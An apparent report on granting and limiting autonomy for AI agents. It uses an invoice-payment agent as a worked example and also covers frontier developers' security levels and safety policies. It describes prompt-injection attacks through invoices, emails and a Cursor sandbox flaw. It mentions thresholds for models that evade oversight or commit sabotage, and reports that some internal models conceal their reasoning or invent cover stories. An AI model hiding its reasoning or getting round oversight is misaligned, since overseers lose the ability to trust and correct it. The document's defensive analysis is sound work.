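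Sandboxes can also have security flaws. Help Net Security reports a flaw in the coding agent Cursor that let an attacker tamper with the environment in which the agent ran its commands. Approved commands that looked harmless could then deliver the attacker's code. Someone has to keep track of such flaws and install the fixes.

The bank's agent is harder to deal with. Grading the controls it depends on might reveal a weak one that the programme grade had hidden, but the controls could also all be run consistently enough to reach level 3 and still be ineffective. If the bank's well-maintained defence lets through 5 per cent of hidden instructions, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 per cent, chance of succeeding at least once. Good grades should therefore be a condition for granting autonomy, but the bank also needs test results and a hard limit on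 the damage one successful attack can do.

### The weakest necessary control

A better rule is to grade only the controls that this deployment relies on, and let the weakest of them set the limit. A company can apply it in five steps:

1. It lists the serious harms the agent could cause, such as paying a fraudster or leaking prices.
2. For each harm, it names the controls that are supposed to prevent it or limit the damage.
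3. It imagines that one of these controls has failed. If the remaining controls would keep the harm acceptable, that control isn't necessary. If not, it is.
4. It compares the grade of each necessary control with the minimum for the scope it wants.
5. It grants the highest scope at which every necessary control meets its minimum.

In symbols, where g(i) is the grade of control i and m(i, s) is the minimum for that control in scope s:

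permitted scope = the highest s at which g(i) ≥ m(i, s) for every necessary control i

The rule uses only the order of the levels, so it avoids the problem with averages. Under this rule, the invented accounting firm has to show that it maintains the isolation but doesn't need a prompt-injection team. The invented bank can't use its excellent policies to make up for a poor defence against fraudulent invoices.

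Existing schemes also let the lowest grade determine or limit the overall one. Cochran's caps keep a company's overall stage within one stage of its lowest pillar. The ML Test Score, a 2017 checklist for machine-learning systems, uses the lowest of its four section scores as the overall score so that a team can't neglect any section. Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, cite the ML Test Score as a model for their own scheme, which grades one released version of an agent instead of the organisation that runs it.

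AgentStripes rates 40 capabilities from 0 to 3, such as whether a run can continue without limit, and separately records how strong the evidence is. The ratings produce a weighted score, but a release must also meet the minimum requirements for its level, from 0 to 7 "stripes". Levels above 2 require someone to demonstrate the safety behaviours in actual runs. When Naik and colleagues applied the scheme to 30 public agents, the minimum requirements determined the levels, not the weights. They haven't validated the levels yet, so the scheme shows that such a rule is workable but not that it predicts safety.

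A low score should limit autonomy only if the control is necessary. Otherwise, the accounting firm's isolated agent would fail because the firm has no defence against prompt injection, a control the agent hardly needs.

But a manager who wants the agent launched can always argue that the weak control isn't necessary. The company can make this harder by choosing the necessary controls before it sees the grades, and by having someone outside the project carry out step 3. Two controls that could fail for the same reason shouldn't count as backups for each other. For example, if a filter and a second AI model both read the same malicious invoice, it may get past both.

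A minimum is also more sensitive to grading mistakes than an average. If an assessor has a 10 per cent chance of grading any one control too low, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake among seven controls is:

1 − 0.9^7 = 0.52, or 52 per cent

A second assessor should recheck whichever control sets the limit, and anything that only just passed, because a mistake there could change the decision. The choice of evidence may matter more than the choice of assessor. When Naik and colleagues had AI judges assess the same evidence twice, 27 of 30 agents got the same result, compared with only 11 of 22 when the evidence shown to the judges changed.

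Naik and colleagues recorded the level as undetermined for 12 of the 30 agents because the judges hadn't seen the files they needed. A company should do the same with a necessary control that nobody has checked, and treat it as failing until somebody does. Confidence in a control is a poor substitute for checking it. Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research* describes a survey, sponsored by the security vendor Cequence, in which 92 per cent of organisations were confident in their governance frameworks but only 34 per cent check an agent's authorisation at the moment it acts. Cequence sells a product that does this check, so it benefits if the gap looks large. Still, an assessor who accepted the confidence as evidence would grade tool permissions too high at many of these companies.

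### The invoice decision

The company with the invoice agent wants to launch the email-triggered version, which is in AWS scope 4. Its seven controls have these grades: 3 for inventory, 2 for credentials, 3 for tool permissions, 1 for defence against prompt injection, 3 for logging, 2 for the stop mechanism, and 2 for adversarial testing with incident response. The average is:

(3 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 3 + 2 + 2) / 7 = 2.3

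The table below sets minimum levels by scope. It is an illustration, and a company should adjust it to its own risks.

| Control | Company's grade | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Scope 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent inventory and ownership | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Agent identity and credentials | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Tool permissions | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Defence against prompt injection | **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
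| Action logging | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Stop mechanism | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Adversarial testing with incident response | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Scope 1 requires level 2 for credentials and tool permissions because these controls make the agent read-only. An agent that uses an employee's login and is merely told in its prompt not to change anything isn't in scope 1. Scope 4 requires level 4 only for controls that depend mainly on the company's own operations. Statistical limits on a model's behaviour are too unreliable to be a general requirement.

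The company meets every minimum for scope 1 but misses the scope 2 minimum for one control, defence against prompt injection, so the limit is scope 1. The agent may read invoices and show the clerk what it found, but the clerk has to enter each payment. The company also has to remove the agent's ability to email suppliers, because the agent could still leak one supplier's prices to another.

A policy requiring an average of at least 2 would have allowed scope 2. Even a SANS-style cap of one above the lowest grade would have allowed it, because 1 + 1 = 2. If the company improved its logging from 3 to 5, the average would rise to 2.6, although a fraudulent invoice would be just as likely to fool the agent.

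The company now has OWASP's two remedies. To improve the control, it would have to meet the level 2 description for email bodies, attachments and the sender's name. If an assessor then graded the defence at level 2, the limit would rise to scope 2. The company could use the approval version, which is still two scopes below what it wanted.

Reducing what the agent does could get it to scope 2 sooner. Suppose the company stops accepting emailed invoices for this process. Instead, suppliers log in to a portal and fill in a form with an order number, an invoice number, an amount and a due date. The form has no free-text fields. The accounting system rejects anything in the wrong format and takes the bank account from the company's own records, never from the invoice. A clerk starts the agent each morning and approves the payments it drafts.

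Strangers can no longer send the agent instructions, so a defence against prompt injection isn't necessary in the same way. The company now depends on the form and the format check, and it has to grade those too. They are much easier to assess than a prompt-injection defence because an amount is either a number or it isn't. An assessor can test this by submitting a sentence as an invoice number and checking that the system rejects it.

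If the format check earns a 2, the lowest grade among the necessary controls is 2, so the limit is scope 2. The agent is within that limit because it can only draft. To confirm this, the assessor takes the agent's credentials and tries to release a payment directly. Scope 3 is still ruled out because credentials, the stop mechanism and adversarial testing are all graded 2, and each would need a 3.

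| | Emailed invoices | Portal invoices |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent reads | Free text from anyone | Fixed fields from suppliers who have logged in |
| Control that blocks the next scope | Defence against prompt injection, at 1 | Credentials, stop mechanism and adversarial testing, all at 2 |
| Highest scope allowed | 1 | 2 |
| What the agent may do | Show the clerk the invoice details | Draft payments for approval |

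A login shows which account sent an invoice, but not whether the invoice is correct. A supplier can overcharge, and a criminal can steal a supplier's password. A trusted source can also become malicious. Help Net Security describes a software package for connecting agents to email whose publisher released fifteen clean versions before adding a line that stole data. The clerk should therefore compare each draft with the original order, even when the supplier has been reliable for years.

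The redesign may also remove the need for an agent. Once every invoice arrives in fixed fields, an ordinary program can match it to an order and draft the payment, without following any instructions hidden in the invoice. Cochran's Principle of Least Agency, the counterpart of least privilege for agents, requires an organisation to confirm that autonomy is necessary before it works out an agent's permissions and identity. Autonomy probably isn't necessary for the portal invoices. An agent might still help with invoices that don't match an order, perhaps by finding the relevant delivery note and explaining the difference to the clerk.

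The company should ask this before it grades anything, because the answer may make the grading unnecessary. People often notice the answer only after they have made the task safe enough to describe precisely.

If the company deploys the agent, it should write the decision down. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* suggests a table with one row for each workflow, listing the autonomy level, the accountable person and the date the permission expires. In this agent's row, the company might write that the agent may draft payments of up to $5,000 to accounts on file, a clerk approves each one, the finance director is accountable and the permission expires in six months.

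### Whether human approval can replace mature controls

The company might object that scope 2 doesn't need a level 2 defence against prompt injection because a clerk approves every payment. Meta's Rule of Two partly supports this view, but it doesn't specify how good the human reviewer has to be.

Approval works only if the clerk can notice that something is wrong. If the clerk sees a summary the agent wrote, a hidden instruction in the invoice may have shaped the summary as well as the payment. OWASP's list of top agent risks includes this kind of problem under "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes it as using people's over-trust in agents to manipulate them or extract sensitive data. The clerk needs to see the original invoice and the company's own supplier record, preferably before seeing the agent's recommendation.

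The clerk also needs time. Suppose a careful check takes 90 seconds and the clerk has two hours a day for approvals. That allows 80 checks:

(2 × 3,600) / 90 = 80

If the agent drafts 240 payments a day, the clerk has 30 seconds for each. The company can hire two more clerks, cut the number of drafts or accept worse checks. It usually ends up with worse checks without deciding to, because the queue is still empty at five o'clock and nothing looks different from outside.

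When fraud is rare, it is hard to detect a clerk who approves every invoice without reading it. If 5 of 10,000 invoices a year are false, that clerk makes the right decision 99.95 per cent of the time. The company needs to know what share of false invoices the clerk catches, which it can measure by adding false test invoices to the queue, with a block in the bank's system in case the clerk approves one. If the clerk catches 18 out of 20, the catch rate is 90 per cent, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 97 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that it is above 90 per cent, the company would need 29 catches in a row, since 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. The tests should come on ordinary busy days and include some that the agent presents persuasively.

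A second approver helps less than people expect. If each approver independently misses 20 per cent of false invoices, only 4 per cent get past both. But two people who read the same misleading summary don't make independent mistakes, and each may relax because the other is checking. In the worst case, the second approver catches nothing the first missed, and 20 per cent of false invoices still get through.

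Companies often save time by approving low-risk actions automatically. This can be reasonable, but an attacker then knows what to imitate. In the Cursor flaw, the list of automatically approved commands made the attack easier because those were exactly the commands the attacker needed. If a company automatically approves payments under $500, a fraudster can send 40 invoices for $499 and collect $19,960. A limit on the daily total removes most of that risk, and the company should set it in the bank's system, where the agent can't change it.

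An organisation can also save time by letting the agent act while people watch for problems. This replaces approval with detection, which is slow at many companies. In the Cequence survey, as Global Security Mag reports, 32 per cent of organisations could automatically detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes, while 55 per cent needed hours and manual steps. If an agent can schedule 20 payments an hour of up to $5,000 each, and the bank sends the money immediately, every hour of delay could cost another $100,000.

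Approval also depends on several of the controls it is supposed to replace. If tool permissions are weak, the agent may be able to pay without approval. If credentials are weak, somebody else may be able to approve in the clerk's name, and if the logs are poor, nobody can tell afterwards what the clerk saw. The same three tests apply to approval as to any other control, and it can be at level 1, for example if it stops when the clerk is on leave, becomes a formality at the end of the month, or covers payments but not changes to bank details.

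Human approval can make up for a weak defence against prompt injection when an agent takes only a few valuable actions and a person can check each one against an independent source. A clerk who approves ten payments a day, each against a signed order, might be a better safeguard than a level 2 filter. A company with good test results for that clerk could reasonably make an exception to the table and let the agent make payments with the clerk's approval. It would have to withdraw the exception if the volume grew to 240 payments a day, even if the agent, the clerk and every grade stayed the same.

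## Setting the required level by the attacker

The minimum levels in the invoice company's table cover how reliably the company runs each control, but not how strong an attack the control can withstand. Suppose the company phones every supplier before changing the supplier's bank details, and has never missed a call. The check deserves a good grade for reliability, but it won't stop a criminal who has taken over the supplier's phone line.

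A second kind of ladder measures how strong an organisation's controls are. Each level corresponds to a kind of attacker, and an organisation reaches the level when its controls would stop that attacker. The Australian government uses such a ladder for ordinary office networks. Developers of the most advanced AI models use another to decide how well to guard a model.

### The Essential Eight

The Essential Eight are eight basic protections, including updating software, requiring more than one factor at login and keeping backups. They come from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency that includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre. ASD's *Essential Eight Assessment Process Guide 2022* (2022) describes three target levels, plus a level 0 for organisations that fall short of level 1. ASD calls these "maturity levels", but they don't correspond to CMMI's.

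The table is based on summaries from three security vendors: AC3's *Essential Eight what are the four maturity levels*, Tenable's *Executive Overview* and a page by Hunto AI.

| Level | Attacker the protections should stop |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. The organisation has no viable defence. |
| 1 | Someone who tries publicly available attacks on any system that happens to be vulnerable |
| 2 | Someone who puts a modest amount of extra effort into choosing targets and improving their methods |
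| 3 | Someone with significant capability who is after this organisation in particular |

Each organisation picks its own target level. AC3 quotes advice to base the choice on how attractive the organisation is to attackers and how much an incident would hurt it. A pension fund and a garden centre could run identical software and reasonably choose different levels. ASD also tells organisations to think more about attackers' methods than about who the attackers are. *ACSC introduces Essential Eight zero level cyber maturity* reports that a group capable of advanced methods may use them against one target and basic methods against another. Level 1 can therefore stop even a very capable group if it isn't willing to put more effort into that victim.

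According to Cybernion's *Essential Eight maturity levels*, an organisation's overall level is the lowest level among its eight protections. An organisation with seven protections at level 3 and backups at level 1 is therefore at level 1. This rule resembles the weakest-control rule for agents, except that it covers the same eight protections for everyone, whether or not a particular deployment depends on them.

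ASD designed the Essential Eight for Windows-based networks connected to the internet, so a good result is weak evidence that an AI agent is secure. The useful part for agents is the method for choosing a target maturity level.

### RAND's five security levels

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who steals them can run the model on their own computers and may be able to remove its safeguards. In a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues examined how developers could prevent such theft. Irregular, the security company that one of them runs, summarises the report in *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to that summary, they distinguished 38 kinds of attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. They defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each based on a stronger attacker than the last.

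| Level | Attacker the security should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who take an opportunity when they see one |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | The leading state hacking organisations, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations, when the theft is a top priority |

RAND and other researchers have since built on these levels. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which are harder to guard because a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn the top level into requirements for data centres. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level in the United States, which suggests that American developers have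 not yet reached it.

Nevo and colleagues also listed example measures for each level, but warned that the list was neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A developer that claims SL3 might mean that it has put that level's measures in place or, as Google does, only that it aims to stop the same attackers.

### Which capability calls for which standard

Anthropic and Google both publish policies that link what a model can do to the security it needs. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July sets out the company's own plans alongside its recommendations for the whole industry. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, covers Google DeepMind's models. The table gives the security each company recommends.

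| Company | What the model can do | Recommended security for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Anthropic | Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Roughly SL4 |
| Anthropic | Automate the work of its researchers, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Roughly SL4 |
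| Google | Help attackers with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ |
| Google | Help with cyberattacks enough to add severe harm | SL2+ |
| Google | Change people's beliefs and behaviour enough to add severe harm (exploratory) | SL2+ |
| Google | Speed up AI development well beyond its historical rate | SL3 |
| Google | Fully automate any Google team that works on AI capabilities, at similar cost | SL4 |

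Google added its own level, SL2+, in April. It consists of SL2 plus measures, such as background checks for staff with sensitive access, against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Nevo and colleagues place those attackers at SL3, so SL2+ is best read as a partial defence against them.

Google considers more than the strongest likely attacker when it sets the level. It accepts that states might want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but argues that defenders can use AI too and that tighter security would slow innovation. For weapons, it reasons that the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it. The weapons argument seems weaker, because a more capable group could steal the weights and publish them.

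Besides securing the weights, each policy addresses what people do with the model and what the model does by itself. Anthropic's fourth threshold covers models that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Here Anthropic asks for a strong argument that the model won't commit such sabotage, rather than a RAND level. The argument might rest on restricted access, monitoring, or evidence that the model lacks the ability or the inclination.

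In April, Google also added lower thresholds called tracked capability levels, which trigger a lighter version of the process. One applies when a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a significant loss of human control. The attacker in this case is the model itself. Google notes that securing the weights also helps stop a model from copying itself to outside systems, although RAND's levels weren't designed for that.

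Thresholds like these are hard to apply. Anthropic counts its automated-research threshold as met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. Doubling means two years' worth of progress in one. If progress normally multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year, the doubled rate is:

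9 × 9 = 81 times in a year

The July version adds that the threshold isn't met if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. In autumn 2026, the non-profit METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That sounds close to the threshold but doesn't settle whether it has been met, because Anthropic's definition covers capabilities as a whole and compares their progress with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the threshold.

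### If a developer misses the standard

Under Google's framework, an external release goes ahead only after an internal governance body judges the remaining risk acceptable. The security levels are less strict. Google can accept security below the recommended level if it matches the protection of other models with similar capabilities, which is easy if every developer's security is weak. Google can also accept it after judging that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

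Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The original policy required a pause if the safeguards weren't ready before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026.

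Its main argument is that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Critics thought the company had broken a promise, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says it abandoned commitments including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous.

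Anthropic now commits to delay in only two situations, both involving models that have crossed the automated-research threshold. In the first, it has a clear lead and lacks a strong argument that the risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that all its rivals with such models have contained the risk, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is probably the most likely case. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

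The argument about competitors has some force, because a pause by one company wouldn't stop the others. However, it also makes the commitment weakest when competition is fiercest, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. To compensate, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and its board and an independent trust must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing.

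The policy also allows voluntary delays, and Anthropic has since made one. In November it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as people intend). Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer. This is evidence that the company will give up some time for safety, but outsiders can't hold it to such delays because the policy doesn't require them.

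Attacker-based levels can also become easier to meet when a company removes attackers from the list. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders at its third safety level. It argued that its main concern at that level was large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, which doesn't require stealing anything. That may be right, but the change altered the meaning of "we meet level 3", so anyone relying on such a claim needs to know its date and the list of attackers as well as the level.

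### Keeping strong models for internal use

A developer that can't make a model safe enough to release may still want to use it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, describes a debate about this, drawing on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be released safely. Some people favour keeping future models for internal use, and others want the companies to stop training new ones. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

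Internal use removes one group of attackers, the members of the public who would try to misuse the model. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Internal use does little to prevent theft, since the weights still exist and may be more attractive to a state that can't get the model any other way. It may also increase the risk from the model itself. A public chatbot can't usually edit its developer's training code, but an internal research agent might have to. Anthropic expects its sabotage threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and tested.

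The company has deployed the agent to fewer users but has probably given it more agency. Google's framework partly reflects this. It doesn't require safeguards against misuse for models that only Google employees use, but it requires a risk review before "high-risk" internal uses, such as building security systems or automating AI research, once a model reaches the relevant threshold.

Amodei wants the law to go further, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait, which is long enough for some tests but quite short if the model is good at hiding what it does. Mills's sources say that the most advanced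 internal models sometimes conceal their reasoning or invent a cover story for it.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents such limits as part of keeping people in control. According to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, their two principles are that the limits can rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and that a developer must show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each limit. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

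The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n pieces of text that actually came next, then:

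perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. If that probability rises to 1/2, the perplexity falls to 2, so lower is better.

Perplexity is convenient because different developers could calculate it on the same text, but it measures danger only indirectly. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, can make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, and Mills describes it as one of the main sources of recent gains. Two models with the same perplexity could also have access to very different tools. The other tests would have to cover these differences.

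A shared rule would address the problem that led Anthropic to drop its commitment, because a careful developer would no longer fall behind less careful ones. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September for safety work, and cites the cost of that pause as a reason for common standards. Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. Two of those details are who decides whether safeguards are sufficient and what happens to a developer that goes ahead when they are not. Amodei proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or outside testers they license, and would let the authorities block a model that poses unacceptable risks.

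### Using both ladders for one agent

Most companies will never guard model weights, but they can choose which attacker to defend against in the same way. For the invoice agent, three illustrative levels, loosely based on the Essential Eight, might be enough.

| Attacker level | What the attacker does | How to test the control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends the same fake invoice, with a published prompt-injection attack, to thousands of companies | Replay published attacks |
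| 2 | Spends several days studying this company and changes the attack after each failure | Give a skilled tester a week and let them see the agent's responses |
| 3 | Takes over a real supplier's email and phone, or gets help from an employee | Start the test from a genuine supplier account |

The company first decides which attacker it has to stop. The amount at stake is a good guide. Suppose a level 2 attack costs $8,000 in work and succeeds one time in ten. The criminal breaks even when a success brings in:

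$8,000 / 0.1 = $80,000

If the bank limits the agent to $50,000 a day and the accountant would notice the fraud by the next morning, the attack isn't profitable. It becomes profitable if the company raises the limit to $500,000, even though the agent and its controls haven't changed. This estimate of the attacker's profit is rough, because criminals can reuse their work against other companies and some attackers don't want money. A company near the break-even point should plan for the stronger attacker.

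The rule for permitted scope then has a second condition. Every necessary control still needs its minimum process grade, but each one that an attacker could try to defeat must also have withstood the chosen attacker in a recent test. A high process grade can't make up for a low test result, or vice versa.

Suppose the company wants scope 3, which requires level 3 for the process, and has decided that it must stop a level 2 attacker:

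| Control | Process grade | Strongest attacker it withstood | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for hidden instructions | 3 | 1 | A stronger defence, or less outside text for the agent to read |
| Phone call before changing a bank account | 1 | 2 | A deputy, a record of each call and a company-wide procedure |

Both controls fail, but for different reasons. The company already runs the filter well, so more training and paperwork would not improve it. A cleverer phone check would not help if only one clerk ever makes the calls.

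The process grade also matters because a control that nobody maintains can drop a level as attackers improve, even if the control itself doesn't change. Nevo expects AI to make attackers with few resources more dangerous, so a level 1 attacker next year may use methods that take a specialist several days now. A company with a reliable process will repeat the test, notice the drop and repair the control.

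AI developers also need both procedural reviews and attack tests. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The review doesn't cover whether those procedures produced good results, so testers still need to try to steal the model weights.

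## Raising, reducing and withdrawing autonomy after launch

The grades and test results that justify a launch describe the agent and the company at one moment. Afterwards, the supplier may update the model, somebody may connect the agent to another system, or the engineer who ran the stop drills may leave. The company also learns things it couldn't have known before launch, such as how often the agent misreads an amount. It therefore needs a procedure for increasing an agent's autonomy (promotion) and reducing it (demotion).

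*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies its promotion rules to any change that allows at least one consequential action the old limits blocked. Raising the invoice agent's maximum payment from $5,000 to $10,000 would count as a promotion, even though the agent stays in the same AWS scope. A company that reviews only changes of scope could double its possible loss without anyone approving the increase.

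### Starting low and earning more

AWS advises companies to start in scope 1 or 2 and advance gradually as their confidence and security improve. The invoice company has started this way by letting its portal agent only draft payments for a clerk to approve. To build a case for scope 3, the company needs a record of what the agent recommended, what the clerk decided and what happened next. When that record shows that the clerk has consistently agreed with the agent, AWS suggests replacing prior approval with later review, but only for the type of operation the record covers. The agent might pay long-standing suppliers on its own while the clerk still approves the first payment to a new one. AWS expects some limits to remain however good the record is, and a limit on changing a supplier's bank account seems a good candidate.

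The record has to show how accurate the agent's drafts were, because the final payments include the clerk's corrections. If the clerk corrects 6 drafts out of 300, all 300 payments may be right even though the agent got 2 per cent of the drafts wrong.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) gives a timetable for promotion, with levels named after jobs.

| Level | What the agent may do | Minimum record at the previous level | Who approves the promotion |
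|---|---|---|---|
| Intern (scope 1) | Read and report | None | |
| Junior (scope 2) | Act after a person approves | 2 weeks | Technical and business owners |
| Senior (scope 3) | Act, then notify people | 4 weeks, with over 95 per cent accuracy | The same owners and the security team |
| Principal (scope 4) | Act alone within its domain | 8 weeks, with over 99 per cent accuracy | All of these and the risk committee |

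Each promotion also requires security checks, evidence of business value and no critical incidents. These conditions are useful, but the thresholds are loose for payments. An agent that makes 200 payments a day with 95 per cent accuracy gets ten wrong, and a Senior agent sends them before anyone can catch the errors. The framework doesn't require adversarial testing until the Principal level, which is too late for an agent that can already pay people without approval.

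The Alliance describes a healthcare IT team that kept an agent read-only for two weeks, then let it propose fixes for another four weeks. Staff approved more than 95 per cent of its proposals without changes, and the team gained a clear owner and a log of every recommendation. The account ends before the agent acts without approval, so it is not evidence that the later thresholds are safe or unsafe.

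*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) points out that a high approval rate can also mean that the reviewers have stopped checking. It too recommends planting test cases, and the invoice company can use the results to correct its figures. If the clerk corrects 2 per cent of drafts but catches only half of the planted mistakes, the agent's real error rate is probably nearer 4 per cent.

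### How many clean results a promotion needs

Suppose the agent has the same chance p of getting each payment wrong, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that n payments are all correct is (1 − p)^n. To find the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate, the company looks for the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

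The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this shortcut to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The shortcut works well when n is above 30.

| Payments with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | What that limit means at 200 payments a day |
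|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 12 bad payments a day |
| 300 | 1% | 2 bad payments a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 bad payment every five days |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 1 bad payment in a working year of 250 days |

The true rate may be far below the limit, but this evidence can't rule out a rate that high. The company should therefore decide how many bad payments it could tolerate, then work out how much evidence it needs. The first 300 payments take a day and a half, and 3,000 take three weeks. Showing that the agent makes no more than one mistake a year would take three years without a mistake. Few companies will wait that long, so they also have to reduce how much money mistakes can lose, for example with a daily limit at the bank and time to cancel payments.

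Some published promotion rules rely on very little evidence. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a score from 0 to 100, calculated over an agent's last 50 actions. An agent moves up when its score stays above a threshold for the whole window. For the invoice agent, 50 payments are a quarter of a day's work. A rolling window also gives a poor agent many chances to pass. An agent that gets 5 per cent of payments wrong has only an 8 per cent chance of a clean record in any given 50, but if the company keeps watching, a clean run of 50 will turn up after about 240 payments on average. The AWS score combines five measures rather than just counting mistakes, but it has the same problem.

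The company should instead fix the sample size and starting date in advance, then count every payment. One failure needn't end the attempt. With one failure in n payments, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, or 0.16 per cent for 3,000 payments.

Requirements set in weeks have a similar weakness. An agent that makes five payments a week completes only 40 in eight weeks, which leaves an upper limit of about 7 per cent. Keeping the approval step permanently may be better for rare actions, since approving them takes little time.

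A large total can also hide a category with few payments. The rule applies to subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. If only 60 of the 3,000 payments were in foreign currencies, the limit for those is 5 per cent. The company could give the agent more autonomy over domestic payments and continue to require approval for the rest.

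Volume still matters after promotion. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) examines how quickly a company can expand a fleet of self-driving vehicles. It calculates how much more driving the fleet can do before the risk of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit. Safe driving increases that amount, but a larger fleet uses it up sooner. Similarly, if the invoice agent's volume doubles to 400 payments a day, evidence that justified a month of operation justifies only about two weeks.

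### Where the calculation breaks down

The 3/n rule is almost useless for estimating the risk from an attacker. If 5 in 10,000 invoices are false, a record of 3,000 includes only one or two, so the agent could have a perfect record and still be easy to fool. Attackers also break the rule's assumption of independence, because a criminal who finds an invoice that works will send more like it. Evidence that the agent resists fraud has to come from attack tests, and a hard limit has to cap the losses from attacks the tests miss.

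A model update raises a different problem because the clean record belongs to the old model. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much evidence from winter driving should count towards a self-driving vehicle's assessment for summer driving. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, even though the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. The benefit also levels off as the winter record grows. Their vehicle stays the same, and they leave software updates to future work. A company rarely has such good reasons to believe that a new model is no worse at its particular task, so it is safer to start the count again.

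If the model changes every month, starting again each time would leave the agent only about five days a month at the higher scope, because 3,000 payments take 15 of the roughly 20 working days. The company can avoid most of this delay by staying on a fixed version while it tests the next one in parallel. The new model drafts payments from the same invoices but can't release any, and it takes over only when it has its own record. This works as long as the supplier keeps the old version available.

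A clean record also depends on how thoroughly people looked for mistakes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers to check how thoroughly researchers looked for harm and how long they followed the patients. The invoice company may not discover a duplicate payment until the supplier's next statement arrives, so it shouldn't count last week's payments as clean yet.

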